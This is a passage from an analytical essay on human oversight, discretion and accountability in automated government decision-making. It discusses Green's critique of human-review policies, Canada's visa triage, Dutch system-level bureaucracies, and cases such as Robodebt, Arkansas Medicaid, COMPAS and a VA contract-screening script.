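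Ben Green (2022) makes the most developed argument against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, all of which assume that people can provide it effectively. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

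Green first objects that the evidence contradicts this assumption, since people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and may introduce biases of their own. His second objection is that if reviewers cannot do what a policy expects of them, the policy falsely reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms that would otherwise look unacceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong.

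The cases support the second objection fairly well. Uber pointed to its human reviewers in court but could not show that they did more than approve the software's findings, and the manual step added to Robodebt changed little. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved. Adding a reviewer could therefore make a decision more acceptable without making it better. But the source of the data influenced people's judgements much more than who or what made the decision.

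Green's first objection is too broad if it means that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. In a study that Green himself cites, the Allegheny staff overrode many erroneous scores. Defenders of review can reasonably reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, a separate source of information and the authority to disagree. In the editorial *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) raise similar questions about which options reviewers have, what data they see, how much time they get and how far they are liable for the result.

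But anyone who gives this reply also accepts much of Green's argument, because a law can require a reviewer without providing any of these conditions. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and let the public review the plan, all before adopting it. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. For a benefit claim or a fraud accusation, a delay of some months seems minor compared with the years that governments later spent on refunds.

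### Different jobs for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often make the mistake of requiring a human without first deciding what that person is for. The three disagree about how good human judgement is, so they argue neither for nor against human review in general. They identify nine roles for the human, which can overlap.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
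|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the result to unusual circumstances or counter bias | Staff who reject false matches in passenger records |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Operators who shut Salem's reactor down by hand |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A bank employee who explains a blocked payment |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A manager who hears a driver before closing his account |
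| Accountability | Take responsibility or liability | The safety driver in Uber's test car |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof of action or represent human values | An employee who signs off findings unread |
| Friction | Slow the process down | An official who must approve each benefit cancellation |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A driver on a train that can run itself |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | An airline agent who helps a traveller with no boarding pass |

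A reviewer who succeeds in one role may fail in another. Someone who listens to a suspended driver for half an hour treats him with respect, but she can't correct a mistake if she has no power to reopen his account. An official who must approve every cancellation slows the agency down, which may prevent thousands of simultaneous mistakes even if she judges individual cases no better than the software. The safety driver in Tempe was there to prevent a crash, but without an alert from the system she was more likely to be blamed for one than to brake in time.

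Crootof and colleagues also warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that an agency can get the strengths of both by combining a fast, consistent program with a person who understands context, when people work differently once a machine does part of the job. A pilot who seldom flies by hand loses practice, and the autopilot tends to hand over the plane in the hardest conditions. An official who approves 200 correct recommendations in a row will probably look less closely at the next one.

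One proposal is to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as governments already do with railways and nuclear reactors. This can mean restricting the human. Reactor operators, for example, have little power to override an automatic shutdown. Giving them more would make the plant seem more subject to human control but would probably make it less safe.

### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department has tried to protect officials from automation bias by hiding its software's analysis from them. The software sorts applications for temporary resident visas, such as those for holidays and family stays, into groups by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's official account of this system with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

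The software can decide on its own that a routine applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but an officer still checks for other reasons to keep the person out, such as a security concern. Only officers can refuse an applicant, and they don't see the software's rules or its analysis of the application. This is better than telling a reviewer that a file is suspicious without telling her why. An officer might still infer something from receiving a file that the software has not approved, but she gets no score that could anchor her judgment.

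The department also chose a decision tree, a simple model that reaches its result through a series of questions a person can follow. Canada's National Research Council reviewed it and suggested trying more complex methods. The department kept the tree because it is easier to explain. It retrains the model every three months, tests it for bias and records when officers override a result.

Canada requires its agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about a system's risks and safeguards. The assessment for visa decisions has 65 questions on risk, but only nine require a longer explanation, and supporting documents are repeatedly listed as not public. An applicant can learn that the department tests for bias, but not how it tests or what it found.

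One Reddit user described a friend who had applied for a transit visa for a four-hour layover in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the layover and was refused on the grounds that his assets and financial situation were insufficient for the trip. Other applicants asked how much money they should show, or whether owning property or holding an American visa would help. They tried to work out the officers' criteria by comparing cases, which helps people in common situations more than those in unusual ones.

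Das and colleagues also found that applicants' accounts of waiting contrasted with the department's official assessment, which rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". On Reddit, one applicant wrote that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, and a pregnant woman worried that her parents would not get visas in time for the birth. Faster approval of routine applications does little for people whose cases the software leaves to officers.

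This evidence about applicants is thin. Only about 160 of the 3,227 Reddit posts that Das and colleagues collected (5%) were specifically about these visas, and people with a refusal or a long delay are more likely to post. The posts also don't establish that the software caused the delays, and it could not have issued the refusals. The complaint about the transit visa is about a human officer who gave a standard reason. Canada's officers have real discretion, but that alone did not give this applicant an explanation he could use. He might have had a better chance of correcting a mistake if the letter had said how much money the officer expected for a four-hour stop.

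### When review changes the outcome

A reviewer improves a system's accuracy only if she reverses more wrong decisions than correct ones. Suppose software flags 1,000 people for fraud, 800 of them innocent, and the agency acts against everyone the reviewer does not clear.

| Review | Innocent people still accused | Guilty people still accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
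| None | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Clears 5% at random | 760 | 190 | 80% |
| Clears 50% at random | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Clears 90% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty | 80 | 180 | 31% |

A reviewer who clears half the people at random disagrees with the software constantly, yet the remaining accusations are as unreliable as before. A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of good review. Let *W* be the number of wrong accusations and *R* the number of correct ones, and suppose the reviewer reverses a share *s* of the first and *u* of the second. If a false accusation does harm *a* and a missed fraud does harm *b*, review reduces total harm when

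*Wsa* > *Rub*.

The careful reviewer in the last row clears 720 innocent people and 20 guilty ones. Leaving aside the cost of employing her, her work reduces harm if one missed fraud is less than 36 times as harmful as one false accusation.

To make *s* much larger than *u*, the reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use. In Australia, weekly pay records would have exposed most of the false debts, but rechecking the annual total would not have exposed any. The reviewer also needs either to know what triggered the flag or, as in Canada, not to know that the case was flagged, because knowing only that a case is suspicious encourages her to look for something wrong.

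Time limits how much evidence a reviewer can use. A reviewer with 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which may be enough to compare two dates of birth but not to call an employer and wait for an answer. An agency that wants more thorough reviews has to hire more people or flag fewer cases, so raising the threshold for flagging a case can improve the review of those that remain.

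Reviewers need authority in practice as well as on paper. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers know they may override the system, and that doing so not harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they finish. If approving a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons, most reviewers will learn to approve. Reviewers also need a sensible alternative, such as reclaiming only the €200 a family cannot document instead of the whole €10,000.

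A reviewer who checks a decision before the agency acts on it can prevent the harm a mistake would cause. A later review can only shorten that harm, and only if someone starts it. The agency should therefore leave the benefit or account in place until the reviewer has finished, if the case can wait. If it can't, as when a thief may withdraw a payment within minutes, the agency can act first and send the case to a reviewer automatically, because waiting for a complaint would leave out people who never received the notice or gave up.

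Agencies can also test whether their reviewers catch mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests training reviewers with cases the software is known to get wrong. An agency could mix similar cases into the ordinary workload, along with some the software gets right, and use the results to estimate *s* and *u*. It would need separate statistics for different groups of people to detect selective adherence. If reviewers approve most of the planted mistakes, the agency should reduce their workload, give them better evidence or stop using the software for those decisions.

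## Who gains and who loses power

Before automation, welfare officials interpreted many rules themselves, and two officials might interpret the same rule differently. Automation takes much of this power away from them. An official who reviews a computer's decision can usually correct it only within rules that other people have written into the software. Researchers disagree about who gains this power. It may pass to programmers, managers, software companies or elected politicians, and citizens may also gain some when they no longer depend on an official's goodwill.

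### Officials who knew the students

In a 1980 book on American public services, the political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for the police officers, teachers and welfare workers who deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion over what each one gets. They have more cases than they have time for, and no rulebook covers every situation, so they develop routines for coping. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy. A parliament may create a benefit, but a claimant receives whatever the officials in her local office usually give people like her.

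*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how officials who decided individual cases disappeared from two large Dutch agencies. One of them awarded student grants, which the education ministry long treated as a favour. Its officials decided whether applicants were gifted and poor enough to receive a grant, and how much to give them. They knew most of the students, phoned some to ask how they were doing and checked their progress with the dean. This discretion helped some students with unusual problems, but it also let officials give women less than men on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he might decide that the student could pay for his own education.

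The ministry's first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored records and printed decisions. Printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which required a standard way of assessing applicants, so automating one step led the ministry to formalise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail, and clerks typed students' forms into a computer that made the decision and printed it. A person looked at the application only if the student formally objected. Later, students began entering the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs started to disappear too.

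### From a police officer to a camera

Until 1990, Dutch speeding cases fell under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, depending partly on the impression the driver made. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor considered the circumstances and could lower the fine or drop the case. A judge decided the cases that remained.

In 1990, a new system moved ordinary speeding into administrative law. A camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central agency's computers send out the fine. Nobody with legal training assesses the case unless the driver appeals. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed amount, whatever the reason. Previously, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, but the new law did not allow this. At first, the notices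 left out the agency's phone number because its managers thought the public should not be able to contact it.

Bovens and Zouridis divide the change into three stages:

| | Street-level bureaucracy | Screen-level bureaucracy | System-level bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses cases and organises the work | Carries out and controls the whole process |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless the citizen objects |
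| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Officials' discretion over cases | Ample | Little | None |
| Boundaries with other agencies | Strict | Strict | Fluid, with shared data |

The argument covers only "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. Such agencies automate more easily when the law consists of if-then rules, the organisation is centralised, and managers who want efficiency support the lawyers and system designers. A law that requires an official to weigh several interests is much harder to program.

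### Where the discretion went

According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion in these agencies moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decide what a vague term means, which definition to use and which databases to connect. For instance, the designers of the student grant system coded the rules on travel expenses using an interpretation that a court later rejected. That interpretation applied to every student, whereas an official who misread the rule would have affected only the students she handled.

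The two researchers acknowledge that this has a real benefit, since an official's personal dislikes no longer affect a grant or a fine. The software, they write, "will not look out the window" to see who has come by car. They also cite research that found the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when software fully supported them. Most mistakes occurred when the software covered only part of a decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Partial automation, in which an official works at a screen, may therefore be the worst of the three stages.

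But strict application can also be arbitrary if it ignores facts that matter, like the missing traffic sign. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result, and panels of citizens who can report recurring problems. They also propose that parliament examine how an agency plans to turn a new law into software, and that agencies publish their decision trees. In the two Dutch cases, politicians had approved the legislation and the spending on computers but never openly debated whether they wanted agencies without case officials.

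### How well the claim has held up

Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) returned to the argument in *Automated Discretion* with two newer Dutch cases. In 2014 a computer made 77% of decisions on child benefit. Software also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year, and it selected the remaining returns, roughly 1.1 million, for officials to review.

The agencies had also come to rely on one another's records and decisions. When a child is born, the municipality's record goes to the child benefit agency, whose decision then starts an application for another benefit at a third agency. The tax authority's figure for a person's income likewise determines what other agencies pay her. An error at one agency can therefore spread to others. In the systems studied, staff sometimes could not delete a retracted decision and had to add a note that it was wrong.

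These cases support the claim that case officials lost discretion, but they make it less certain that identifiable designers now hold it. Programmers had added to the systems for years, and even IT experts could no longer separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, so some rules may not be anyone's current choice. Zouridis and colleagues found that developers at the traffic fines agency, who worked in a separate building and proposed their own improvements, had considerable freedom. So did data analysts, who look for patterns in the records. But both groups needed a minister or senior manager to approve their proposals, so they had influence without formal authority. How much power they have depends on whether the minister or manager understands a proposal well enough to refuse it.

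They also conclude that officials' personal prejudices no longer affect how benefits are allocated. This is probably true of fixed-rate child benefit. But agencies can still discriminate, as the Dutch data protection authority's findings on nationality in the tax authority's risk model showed the same year.

Some officials keep more discretion than the theory predicts. The 2020 chapter cites research on Dutch inspectors who behaved strategically to protect their freedom. It also cites studies in which officials could still influence a result through the information they entered.

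de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested this with a survey of 549 inspectors from the Dutch food and product safety authority. The authority was introducing a system called INSPECT, which generated a verdict from an inspector's observations. Inspectors could depart from it only with a supervisor's permission. The researchers compared the 82 inspectors who used the system with those who did not.

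Inspectors who used the system reported slightly less discretion, but the correlation was only −0.11, so use of the system accounted for about 1% of the differences in how free inspectors felt. Users also reported a more legalistic style, with more emphasis on rules and sanctions. But they were slightly more likely to take other people's views into account, including those of colleagues, and no less likely to explain the rules or consider a business's circumstances. Their lower perceived discretion did not explain the differences in style.

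The survey is weak evidence that automation removes discretion. Some of the effects were significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers measured perceived discretion with a single question about whether the enforcement policy felt like a harness. The authority did not assign INSPECT at random, so the inspectors who used it may already have differed from the others. Inspectors in a restaurant kitchen also decide what to record, whereas a student grant depends on data that software can check. The survey is therefore better evidence about partial automation than about agencies that have no case officials left. The Dutch government abandoned INSPECT in 2019 because of its cost and poor management.

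### Technical choices that settle political questions

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that designers gain power because the way they build something can settle a political dispute. In his best-known example, the planner Robert Moses built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed this story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway.

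Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which was expensive and suited large farms. Winner cites an estimate of 32,000 lost jobs. The number of growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though Californians never voted on whether they wanted fewer and larger farms.

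An agency can settle questions about benefits through the design of its software. If its system treats a recipient's failure to reply as grounds for a debt, as Robodebt did, the agency has settled a question that parliament could have debated. If its online form has no space for an explanation, the agency has decided that explanations don't count, and a claimant using the form has no official to argue with about that rule.

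Winner also thought that a few technologies more or less require a particular kind of politics, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. His argument does not extend easily to welfare software, because the same program could run with published rules, a hardship clause and a default that favours the claimant. When an agency says the computer leaves it no choice, an earlier decision by the agency usually created that constraint.

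### Why legislators struggle to control code

Legislatures give agencies power because they cannot handle every case themselves. The usual American justification, as Calo and Citron (2020) explain in *The Automated Administrative State*, is that agencies have expertise that Congress lacks and can respond flexibly as conditions change. Political scientists analyse this as delegation from a principal (the legislature) to an agent (the agency). The agent knows more about its work than the principal does and may have aims of its own, so the principal needs ways to check on it.

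Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee government agencies. It can use "police patrols", such as audits and hearings, or rely on "fire alarms", meaning complaints from people an agency has harmed. Fire alarms take legislators much less effort, but they work only if people realise that something has gone wrong.

If 200 officials each handle 500 cases a year and each has a 10% chance of misreading a new provision, about 20 of them will get it wrong, affecting around 10,000 of the 100,000 cases. If a single team of programmers instead writes the rule into software, with the same 10% chance of misreading it, there is a 90% chance that no case is wrong and a 10% chance that all 100,000 are. The average is still 10,000, but the political consequences differ. When only some officials make the mistake, a claimant may find out that her neighbour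 received a benefit she was refused, whereas software gives everyone the same wrong answer, so claimants can't spot the error by comparing results.

Software has an advantage once somebody finds a mistake, because one correction can fix the rule for every future case. It could also be easier to audit. An auditor can run a thousand invented cases through a program in an afternoon and compare the results with the statute, which would be impossible with 200 officials. But the auditor needs access to the program and enough expertise to choose revealing cases, and legislatures often have neither.

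Control is harder when a private company supplies the system, because the agency must then supervise a contractor of its own. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and hired a software company to build an algorithm to do it instead. This was the system that cut an amputee's care on the grounds that he had no foot problems. According to Calo and Citron, it harmed nearly half of the Medicaid recipients in the state, some of whom were left for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and its creators could not or would not explain it. The agency and its partners had also missed the errors that the claimants' lawyers found.

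Calo and Citron conclude that such automation undermines the reason for having agencies. They ask why Congress shouldn't hire the software company directly if an agency has no expertise in its own system. This is a good argument against what Arkansas did, but it applies less to agencies that build and understand their own tools. American nuclear regulators can review the safety analysis behind the setpoint that triggers a reactor's automatic shutdown, so the automation does not replace their expertise. Calo and Citron would still let agencies use the technology, and they recommend systems that increase an agency's knowledge, for example by modelling the likely effects of a policy before the agency chooses it.

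### Rules made without a public procedure

American law separates general rules from decisions about individuals. An agency that makes a general rule normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. An agency that decides an individual's case has to notify the person and give her a chance to respond. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automated systems combine rulemaking with individual decisions without following the procedures for either. Programmers who alter a rule by turning it into code can affect thousands of people, even though they have no authority to make policy and the public can't see what they did.

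Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment, as Calo and Citron recount. It ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law, and required staff to ask applicants whether they were "beggars". Most such errors were made by accident or through inattention. The programmers had thus made policy without meaning to, which is harder to prevent than a deliberate seizure of power because no one thinks there is anything to report.

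Programmers can also influence policy before they write any code. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who said IT specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. An agency may come to prefer a yes-or-no question even when a more flexible rule would be fairer. If it then cuts staff, that choice may be hard to reverse. Florida cut the workforce of its family services department by 43% after automating benefits, and many of the people who knew how to apply a flexible rule presumably left.

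Citron's contrast with public rulemaking makes past practice look somewhat more open than it was. The street-level bureaucrats Lipsky described also made policy without inviting comments, and American agencies can issue many interpretations of their rules without a public procedure. Code is at least written down, so an agency could publish it, whereas an official's habits may not be recorded anywhere. Citron's objection is still serious because one piece of code applies to everyone at once, much as a formal rule does. When programmers have to choose between two plausible readings of a statute, there is a good case for announcing the choice and letting people comment on it. But applying the full procedure to every software update would slow even urgent corrections.

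### Classification in markets, bureaucracies and democracies

Farrell (2025) complains in *AI as Governance* that political scientists have said remarkably little about AI, although it reduces complicated facts to simpler ones that people can act on, as governments have always done. Markets, bureaucracies and democracies all do this. A price summarises what it takes to produce something, the category "unemployed" summarises a person's situation for a benefits office, and an opinion poll summarises what millions of citizens want. Each summary leaves information out, but a large society could not function without such summaries.

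AI can sort people and things into categories automatically and at enormous scale, so those who control it help determine which differences between people count. Farrell observes that engineers tend to count themselves among the "we" who design such systems, not the "they" whom the systems sort. Platform owners care much more about economies of scale than about individual mistakes. Amazon uses AI to hire and fire self-employed delivery drivers, and one of the system's engineers told Bloomberg that executives had expected it to make a mess and had asked only how big a mess to accept.

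In their essay on "high-tech modernism", Farrell and Fourcade write that algorithms classify people as a bureaucracy does but also adjust continually, as a market does. This combination makes decisions hard to contest. People can usually read the definition of a bureaucratic category and appeal before it changes, but a platform may have changed its category by the time a driver or seller asks about it.

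The effect on democracy is more speculative. Politicians rely on surveys to learn what the public thinks, and Farrell notes that surveys also influence what people regard as the public. AI might help politicians understand citizens who cannot express their interests in technical language, but it might also flood political debate with nonsense. Nobody had used AI to improve democratic decision-making on a large scale when he wrote, so there was little evidence for either prediction.

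Farrell also doubts that the technology gives rulers as much control as its admirers and critics suppose. He cites unpublished research on China, where surveillance systems predict political trouble poorly without other sources of data. Citizens hide their opinions when they expect the state to watch them, so the data leave out what the government most wants to know.

### Rules learned from data or applied by a language model

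Bovens and Zouridis were writing about rules that people had programmed. When a model learns its rules from past cases instead, the officials who handled those cases keep some influence over later decisions. With the Dutch childcare model, their judgements could affect families whose files they never opened.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* explains why unusual people may do badly under such rules. Training a model to perform well on average sacrifices performance in rare situations to improve it in common ones. Members of small groups, and people whose circumstances are new, may get worse results without any sign that the model is uncertain. The patterns the model uses may not correspond to any human concept, so publishing it would not give citizens the readable decision tree that Bovens and Zouridis wanted.

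Optimists reply, in Farrell's summary, that a learned system makes some choices clearer because its designers have to state what it should maximise or minimise, whereas traditional guidelines for officials often leave the trade-offs vague. A legislature could in principle decide how many false accusations it would accept to catch one more fraud. But a claimant can't learn from the goal alone why the model flagged her.

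With a language model, people can write the rule in ordinary English, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did in 2025 to look for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program that used a language model to judge from each contract's text whether the department could do without it. He labelled the dispensable ones "munchable" and instructed the model to keep contracts that directly supported patient care. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported in June 2025 that he had no background in health care or government.

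The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each, so the model could miss whatever came later. It also wrongly valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. By the time of the investigation, the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. Lavingia told ProPublica that the code had made mistakes and that he would never recommend simply following its output.

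People at the department still had to cancel the contracts, so these decisions were not automatic, and they concerned companies rather than claimants. The case nevertheless shows how a language model changes the designer's power. Congress, or at least the department's medical staff, might have wanted a say in what counts as direct support for patient care, such as whether maintaining a laboratory machine qualifies. Anyone who obtained the instructions could read them, which is an improvement on thousands of lines of code. But the instructions left such questions open, so the model in effect settled them contract by contract. A legislator could approve every word of the instructions and still not know which contracts the program would flag.

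### What lawmakers and claimants can gain

Many of these criticisms assume that the people who held discretion before automation used it better. Lawmakers have long complained that officials ignore or distort the law. If parliament decides that women and men should receive equal grants, software can apply the decision to every case on the same day, while an official who disapproves might resist it for years. On this view, automation returns power to elected lawmakers. Bovens and Zouridis accept much of this argument and describe the system-level bureaucracy as the high point of rule by law, provided that someone checks the designers.

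Claimants whom officials treated badly can gain even more from automation. A person who received less because her accent or clothes annoyed an official had little chance of proving it, and she may prefer a rule under which neither matters. De Boer and Raaphorst cite several earlier studies in which automated systems reduced unequal treatment because they took less account of people's individual characteristics. *Digital Discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, suggests that replacing or guiding officials' judgement with technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values, although it can weaken professional values and the relationship between officials and citizens.

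Automation can also help people who would never have applied. When a birth is registered in the Netherlands, the child benefit system prepares an application that the parents usually only have to check. The payment rises automatically after another birth. This greatly helps parents who read poorly or fear government offices. It works well because a birth is easy to record and nearly every family with a child qualifies. A benefit for people too ill to work is harder to grant this way, because the agency has to judge facts that no register contains.

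How much power lawmakers gain depends on who can change the software. When a parliament amends a statute, it still has to make sure the agency updates its program, and the Australian employment department failed to update its program for benefit cancellations. Ministers and senior managers can instruct developers directly, so they may gain more than the legislature. A minister who wants to reinterpret a law harshly no longer needs thousands of officials to go along with it.

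Officials sometimes refuse or complain, as Colleen Taylor did at Australia's benefits agency. Their discretion can protect citizens from the government, though it can also expose them to an official's prejudices. This protection is unreliable because most officials obey and those who object can lose. Farrell points out that bureaucracies staffed by people helped carry out the Nazi mass murders. Still, if a government needs many people to help it do something unlawful, one of them is more likely to object or tell a journalist than if it needs only a few programmers.

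## Who answers for an automatic decision

When an official refused a claim, the claimant, the official's manager, an ombudsman or a judge could ask her for reasons. Software now makes some of these refusals, and the people who shaped that decision may include a programmer who has since left, a supplier, and a minister who read a one-page summary. They may all have had power over the claimant without having to explain how they used it.

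### An actor, a forum and three stages

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process has three stages: information, debate and consequences.

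This definition is narrower than everyday usage. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular forum examines the code and can demand answers. Consulting claimants before launching a system is participation rather than accountability, which comes afterwards. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone still counts as a forum if parliament may act on his findings. American reactor owners easily meet the definition because they must report automatic shutdowns to a regulator that can question them and restrict their licences.

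Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies the three stages to algorithms that learn from data and advise officials. She leaves out fully automatic decisions because they were less common in government, but accountability for them can fail at the same stages.

The information stage fails if the forum cannot find out how a system works. Suppliers often treat their methods as trade secrets, even when a public agency uses them. Serbia's labour ministry repeatedly refused freedom-of-information requests from civil society groups, as Recanati (2024) recounts in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*. Some models are so complex that even their engineers cannot explain a particular result. Simple systems can escape scrutiny too. Robodebt's averaging was easy to understand, but it continued for years because officials hid the legal advice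 against it.

A debate requires reasons that the other side can dispute. Busuioc gives the example of a Wisconsin judge who referred to a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when he sentenced a man to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret from the defendant and the court, but Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that the sentence did not violate his right to due process. A defendant who does not know which facts raised his score can hardly argue that one of them is wrong. This defendant could at least ask how much weight the judge had given the score, which he could not do if software had decided the sentence alone.

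Some developers use a second, simpler program to explain a complex one. Busuioc objects that the simpler program only approximates the original, so it may give a reason that was not the real one. She recommends simple models for serious decisions, and cites research in which models with two or three variables predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which used 137. Her argument is strong wherever the simple model is equally accurate, but weaker for card payments, where a complex model may catch more fraud and a mistake usually delays the customer by a minute.

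The consequences stage depends on the other two, because a forum that cannot identify a mistake has nothing to punish or correct. Consequences can also come too late. Santoro points out in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that residents complain to elected officials about results, although designers fixed the system's priorities long before. He proposes that governments set limits on a system when they buy it. That would help with problems officials foresee and admit to, but not with those they hide, as they did with Robodebt.

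### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a typical government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended it to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. It gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. The machine's software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards that could have prevented the overdoses and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports.

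Nissenbaum identified three other obstacles. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for the harm those programs cause.

A forum can respond to the problem in four ways, according to Bovens. It can hold the organisation responsible, or its head, or all its members equally, or each person for her own part. Suppose an agency's software has raised thousands of false debts:

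- Holding the agency responsible is the quickest way to get refunds, but taxpayers bear the cost.
- Holding its head responsible avoids a long search for the culprit, though it is harsh if her staff deceived her.
- Punishing all the members equally would include employees like Colleen Taylor, who warned her managers about Robodebt.
- Judging each person's own part is the fairest, but it needs an investigator who can demand internal emails, as the Robodebt inquiry could.

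When many people contribute to an automatic decision, it is difficult to assign guilt, but a law can still ensure accountability by naming in advance who must answer for the decision. Nuclear law, for example, makes the licence holder explain a failure whichever contractor caused it. A manager who knows she will have to answer for a program also has a reason to find out how it works before she buys it.

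### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure despite having little control over the system that failed. Blaming that person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, who worked with a misleading control panel, and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

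The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits the description fairly well. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and a year later they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, since investigators found that her phone had distracted her. But Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking and relied on her alone to stay alert through hours in which she had almost nothing to do.

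Experiments on blame for shared control give mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The first is closer to Elish's argument because a person and a machine were driving together.

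A fully automatic decision has no operator to blame, so the blame may fall on the person it harmed. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, agencies treated an unanswered message as the recipient's failure, when they could have asked whether she had received it. Customers may also direct their anger at an airline clerk or call-centre worker who neither made the decision nor can reverse it.

### Why complaints fail

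McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer fire alarms (complaints) to police patrols (routine inspections). Inspectors spend much of their time on cases where nothing is wrong. A complaint points to a real grievance, and a politician who resolves it may gain a vote. The argument assumes that the people an agency harms, or groups acting for them, can tell what has happened.

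In 2020, England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, set grades with an algorithm that took account of each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students all received their results on the same morning in August, knew that an algorithm had been involved, and could often compare its grade with what their teachers expected. They protested outside the education ministry, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after the results came out.

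Most people have much less information. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that biased decisions can govern people who never realise it. A job applicant rejected by a filter may assume that someone else was better qualified. Public registers do not solve this problem. American federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, over twice as many as the year before, according to HKS Student Policy Review's *The Silent Algorithm*. A citizen can learn from such a list that a system exists, but not whether it affected her case.

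Others know about the decision but cannot find out the reason for it. Katyal describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities. After a contractor began using a secret algorithm, her Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. A court found that the contractor had not disclosed the factors in its algorithm or explained the result in her case. She won, but she had to go to court without knowing what she needed to disprove.

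Even someone who knows the reason may lose more by appealing than by paying. Let *D* be the debt, *q* the chance of winning, *c* the cost of the appeal in time and money, and *F* any extra penalty for losing. Considering money alone, an appeal is worthwhile only if

*qD* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*F*.

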